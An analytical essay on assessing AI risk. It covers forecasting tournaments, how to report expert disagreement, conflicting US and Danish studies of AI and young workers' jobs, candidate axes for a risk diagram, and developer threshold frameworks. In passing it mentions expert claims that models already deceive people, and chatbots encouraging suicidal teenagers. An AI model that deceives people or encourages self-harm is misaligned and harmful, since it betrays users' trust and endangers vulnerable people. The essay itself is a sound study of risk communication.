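In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* concludes that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. Language models scored significantly higher than participants expected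 on three standard tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was close on four of five tests of AI ability but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in 2025 were about right on tests of AI ability, but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

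The institute's panel gave a median 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of hard problems in mathematics. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would solve such problems by about 2050.

Because the panel recorded the spread of its forecasts as well as the median of 60%, the outcome of such a question can show which forecasters came closer. The top quarter of experts gave a chance of at least 81%, and the bottom quarter 30% or less. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, an 81% forecast scores 0.04 and a 30% forecast scores 0.49. One event is weak evidence, but scores over dozens of questions would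 show which group of forecasters deserves more weight.

A good record of forecasting AI test scores is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. The forecasters' errors make the superforecasters' 8% probability of faster AI progress look too low. But people who underestimated what AI could do did not necessarily underestimate its danger, which also depends on safeguards, intentions and luck.

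### One number, the whole spread or the camps

A single number is easy to remember and to compare with other risks, and governments need one to calculate an expected loss. Which number they use can change the decision. A $10 billion safeguard that would prevent a $100 billion loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 10%. A minister who used the divided panel's median of 5% would reject it, while one who used the mean of 16.2% would buy it. The mean is the right choice if every expert's view deserves equal weight, because it depends on how high the high answers are and not just on how many there are. But one person's extreme answer can change it a lot, especially in a small panel.

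Publishing the full distribution of estimates avoids having to choose a single number, but many officials misread unfamiliar charts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts on its forecasting panel disagreed widely and were very unsure of their own forecasts. A chart that merges the two hides how much of the spread comes from disagreement and how much from each expert's uncertainty. A count in words would often be enough: "Five of ten experts put the chance at 1% or less, and four put it at 20% or more."

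Even the full spread of estimates does not explain why people disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that people who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent differ partly in how familiar they are with arguments about AI safety. If so, a briefing on those arguments might narrow the gap more than another survey would. Comments in the Delphi study suggest another source of disagreement. Some experts thought current systems could not have goals of their own, while others cited evidence that models already deceive people. Experiments can help resolve that dispute, but they cannot settle who should be responsible for preventing harm, a question that Saeri and colleagues describe as largely a disagreement about values.

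Describing experts as camps can make a small minority look like half the field, and writers may sort people by the wrong trait. In the forecasting panel, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar forecasts, with significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons. A summary that contrasted worried computer scientists with sceptical economists would have invented a division. Summaries should therefore give the number of people in each camp alongside its reasons, even though reporting a split may slightly reduce trust.

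When a panel's forecasts can be scored, assessors should publish the spread and the panel's past record along with the median. Extinction forecasts have no such record, so the most honest short summary gives the exact question, the date, the response rate, how many people answered in each range, and the main reasons on each side. This takes about a paragraph, and a government asked to act on "5%" has good reason to want that detail.

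## A worked AI finding and a risk diagram for AI

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a relative decline of about 15% in the employment of young Americans in AI-exposed jobs, and almost no effect in Danish data. It took the contrast as evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes under different institutions. But the American and Danish studies measured different things, and newer versions of both change what a labour minister should conclude.

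### What the two studies measured

The American result comes from payroll records held by ADP, which runs payroll for employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 is 19% below 110). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

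The headline number was 13% in August 2025 and 16% that November, in an earlier version by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). Both estimates were adjusted for shocks that hit whole firms. The 19% is unadjusted, and the comparable figure for July 2025 was 15%. Treating 13%, 16% and 19% as one series mixes two measures and overstates how fast the gap has grown.

Fortune (2026) reported that critics pushed back as soon as the first version appeared. One rival explanation was that interest rates had begun to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT. The estimate barely changed after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, or after excluding technology firms. The evidence for AI as a cause is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to support their own work, and are steepest in the states that use AI most.

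Other checks weaken the result. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. They note that education may be part of how AI has its effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge schools teach. Education may also be a proxy for something unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic's damage to schooling.

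The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll sample and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference.

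In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) instead asked whether people and firms that use chatbots have fared differently from similar ones that don't. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on users' earnings and hours larger than 2%. The UN panel cited the 2025 version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, and at one point called the Danish effects "macroeconomic", although the study compared individual workers and workplaces.

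The March 2026 version weakens the panel's contrast between countries. Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment declined in exposed occupations in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. They also describe Danish hiring and firing costs as similar to American ones, so the two labour markets differ less than a reader of the UN report might assume.

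The simplest reading of the Danish result is that something other than AI is holding young workers back. But comparing workplaces that adopted AI with those that didn't could also miss an effect of AI. About 41% of workers at "non-adopting" workplaces, where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, had used them anyway. And if employers throughout an occupation hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work, adopters and non-adopters will look alike.

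An American study that also compared firms reached the opposite result. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used job advertisements to identify firms that had adopted AI, and found that these firms cut early-career hiring by 22%. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements are a good guide to who uses the tools.

### From headline to full finding

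A commentator at AEI, an American think tank, wrote that the payroll study "makes it clear that AI is probably disrupting the labor market". The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says they cannot yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause, though the phrase "AI Employment Gap" in its title suggests that it is.

The table rewrites the finding as the IPCC's rules would suggest. It is an illustration, and a panel of labour economists might choose other ratings. The rewrite starts from a headline such as "AI has cut young people's jobs by 15%", which contains two claims that need separate treatment.

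| | The gap | AI's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Young US workers in AI-exposed occupations have fallen behind their peers, by about 19% in payroll data to June 2026 | Generative AI caused a substantial part of the gap |
| Scope | Ages 22–25, full-time, since November 2022; larger firms over-represented | The same |
| Likelihood | None, because the claim describes something already measured | None, because researchers do not agree on a method for estimating it |
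| Evidence | Medium | Limited |
| Agreement | Medium | Low |
| Confidence | Medium that the gap exists nationwide | No level given |
| Dissent | The national survey shows a much smaller gap | Some researchers blame education, remote work or trends older than ChatGPT |
| Main studies | US payroll records, Census Bureau data, Danish records | The same payroll study, Danish comparison of workplaces, US study of job advertisements |

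The left-hand column has a confidence level because several sources point the same way. Census Bureau administrative data, sorted by age and industry, show a similar pattern, and so do the Danish records. The 19% figure comes from the payroll sample alone, so the confidence rating covers the existence of the gap but not its size. The studies that come closest to testing the cause conflict. Under the IPCC's grid, a finding with limited evidence and low agreement is reported with those two ratings and no confidence level.

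A panel that wanted to give a likelihood could attach it to a forecast. The Stanford laboratory behind the payroll study updates its key results every month, so a panel could ask labour economists how likely the gap, measured in the same way, is to exceed 19% in June 2027. If their estimates supported it, the panel could then write "likely (66–100%)" in the finding, and anyone could check the outcome against the data.

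A full finding ends with the evidence that would change it. Confidence in the gap should rise if the national surveys for 2025 and 2026 show one as large as the payroll records do. The evidence against AI as the cause would be stronger if the gap closed while employers' use of AI kept growing. The most useful test would match each American firm's use of AI to its hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot run it because ADP's records don't identify firms. The UN panel recommends that national statistical offices get more data from AI developers, while protecting users' privacy. That data would help more here than another expert survey would.

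Few ministers will read a table like this. In two sentences, the finding might be:

> Payroll records, mainly from larger firms, show that by June 2026 employment of Americans aged 22–25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs since late 2022. National data to 2024 show a much smaller gap. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap AI has caused. In Denmark, a similar decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots.

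The short version omits the ratings, the finding that firms are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the lack of any economy-wide job loss. It keeps the comparison, because without it readers would take "19% lower" to mean "19% fewer jobs than before". If a region had 100,000 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022 and employment there followed the payroll sample, a minister who read "19% fewer" would expect 81,000 today. The actual number would be 89,000, which is 19% below the 110,000 there would have been if these jobs had kept pace.

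The sentence about the cause also needs to be kept, because the remedy depends on the cause. If AI is doing the work that juniors used to do, a government might pay employers to train them, but if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the money would do more good in colleges.

### Looking for AI's thermometer

The same finding would be hard to place on a burning embers diagram. A bar turns yellow only once researchers have attributed an impact to its cause. Researchers have detected a gap in young people's employment but have not attributed it to AI, so an AI bar for jobs would still be white. Many readers would take white to mean no risk.

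The horizontal lines across the diagram are a bigger problem. Temperature works as an axis because instruments measure it, the planet has a single average, warming drives the damage in every bar, and governments have set their targets in degrees. Four measures of AI could replace temperature, but each suits only some of the risks.

| Possible axis | Strength | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Developers can count it before release | Models trained with equal computing power can differ greatly in what they do |
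| Capability scores | They measure ability directly | Tests wear out, and the same ability helps defenders |
| Time horizon | Its unit, human working time, is familiar | It covers mainly software tasks, and many harms need no long task |
| Degree of autonomy | It bears directly on loss of control | It depends on the user and has no unit |

Computing power is the easiest to measure, and the EU's AI Act uses it to presume which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. But the UN panel cites research in which further training made a finished model up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts added another 27%. Developers can also tune small open models to persuade as well as the leading ones. On an axis of computing power, such a model would sit near the white end of a bar for political manipulation, level with models that are much worse at it.

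Test scores come closer to measuring what matters, but they have no natural unit, and models soon approach the maximum score. The best models now answer about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the top score was 36% in 2023. A diagram meant to be compared across successive reports could not use an axis that reaches its limit after three years. Researchers can combine many tests into an index, as Epoch AI does with about 40, but then nobody can say how a ten-point rise would affect a hospital or an election.

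Models with higher scores can also reduce a risk. Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security flaws a month in its Firefox browser in 2025, and with the help of advanced models it fixed 423 in April 2026. An attacker with the same models could have found many of those flaws. Whether a given score belongs in the yellow or the red depends on who gets access to the models first and how quickly people install updates.

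METR's time horizon is measured in a unit that officials can picture, and it has risen fast enough to fill an axis of a risk diagram. It might work fairly well for automated cyberattacks, which take many steps. It would be useless for sexualised deepfakes of children, which the UN panel estimates have affected 1.2 million children in 11 countries, because making one takes only a simple app and a photograph. It would also be useless for chatbots that encourage suicidal teenagers, since a chatbot can do that without managing a long project.

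Autonomy looks like the most promising axis for loss of control, since the panel finds that this risk grows as people give AI systems more independence. But a company can use the same model both to answer questions and to run programs unsupervised, so the model has no single position on the axis. Autonomy levels would also be ranks, like those for self-driving cars. The step from level 2 to level 3 might add far more danger than the step from 3 to 4, but the diagram would show them as the same length.

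The embers diagram plots every climate risk against global average temperature, but no single measure of the thousands of AI systems in use would suit every AI risk. The risk of cyberattacks depends mainly on the strongest model that criminals can obtain, while the risk to jobs depends mainly on how many employers use AI. Each bar could have its own axis, with the cyber bar measured against the hardest test attack that a model has completed alone, but governments could then no longer compare risks as they can on the embers diagram's shared axis. Using the year as the axis for every bar would give them a common axis again, but readers would take the colours for a forecast.

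### Coloured zones and company thresholds

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025, gives each risk its own tests and two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line, instead of placing all risks on a common axis. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and the developer can release it with routine precautions. A model between the lines is in the yellow zone and needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is above the red line, in the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment. When the laboratory tested leading models that year, it placed none in the red zone and most in the yellow zone for persuasion. It could not rule out that most also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

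The colours resemble those of the embers but have different meanings. On an IPCC bar, yellow means that climate change has already caused detectable harm. In the Shanghai framework, yellow is an instruction to the developer about a single model, which may not have harmed anyone. A minister used to climate reports could therefore take a yellow rating for persuasion as proof that AI had already swayed an election. Green could also be read as "no risk", which is why the IPCC dropped it from its draft in 2001.

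American and British developers mostly use thresholds without colours. Each threshold describes an ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards required once a model has it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces these threshold frameworks to the 2024 Seoul summit, where 16 developers signed safety commitments.

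A threshold has a practical advantage over a diagram because it commits someone to act. But the UN panel objected in July that developers define their own thresholds, with no standard tests or outside verification. Two companies could both report that a model was below the threshold for cyberattacks even if their models had quite different abilities. A government can't compare their results on one chart unless the companies run the same tests. A company that later raises its threshold can also make a more dangerous model look as safe as the last one.

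### Proposals for risk models and assessment bodies

Jackson and colleagues want estimates of probability and harm, which could also give such thresholds a firmer basis. The EU and California ask developers to assess systemic risks but leave the methods largely undefined, and regulators can't easily compare assessments that only describe risks. Jackson and colleagues take as their model the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which American nuclear regulators broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates.

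They accept that the method does not transfer directly, because engineers can list most of the ways a pump can fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in settings that nobody specified in advance and can make errors that look like correct answers. They therefore compare two newer approaches. One starts from scenarios, such as a criminal group using AI to attack a power company, and estimates how likely and how harmful each is. The other sets risk thresholds with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it.

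The dependence between steps can matter more than the individual probabilities. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers succeed at each step half the time on average. If the steps are independent, about 3% of attacks succeed. But suppose half the attackers have a capable AI model and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average at each step is still 50%, but about 30% of attacks succeed. An assessor who treated the steps as independent would underestimate the success rate by a factor of nearly ten.

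The main objection is that the numbers would have to come largely from experts, whose estimates of AI risk differ enormously. A precise-looking output could hide those weak inputs, as the 45% probability calculated from the burning embers did. Jackson and colleagues concede that well-calibrated numbers are difficult to get and that large networks become hard to compute. They want independent evaluators to test the models, institutions to keep them up to date, and developers to disclose more to some readers than to others. Their agenda covers catastrophic misuse and parts of loss of control but not unemployment, so it would not help with the finding about young workers.

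That finding needs a body that can get disagreeing researchers to agree on its wording. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that nobody was doing this for AI. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best work on gathering evidence, but thinks it should not take on forming a consensus as well, since it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He thinks the AI summits are too political to form a consensus, and points to the American delegation's shift in emphasis from risk in 2023 to opportunity in 2025.

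He proposes NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, because it can bring the field together and has the reputation to represent it. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He would adopt the IPCC's open nominations, repeated discussion in place of voting, and published record of dissent.

Bommasani expects two objections, that AI researchers disagree too much and that policy is not NeurIPS's business. He answers that a consensus process need not make everyone agree and can report where researchers differ. He also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, and would handle this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. Those rules stop people from reviewing their colleagues' papers, but they would do little about a sponsor with an interest in the whole subject.

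The conference would also bring together the wrong people for some questions. The dispute over young workers is among labour economists, and a vote by 16,000 machine-learning researchers would not settle it. Bommasani wrote before the UN panel was formed. The panel covers a wider range of disciplines, so it is better suited to such questions. It could start by inviting the American and Danish teams to write one paragraph together, including the points on which they still disagree.
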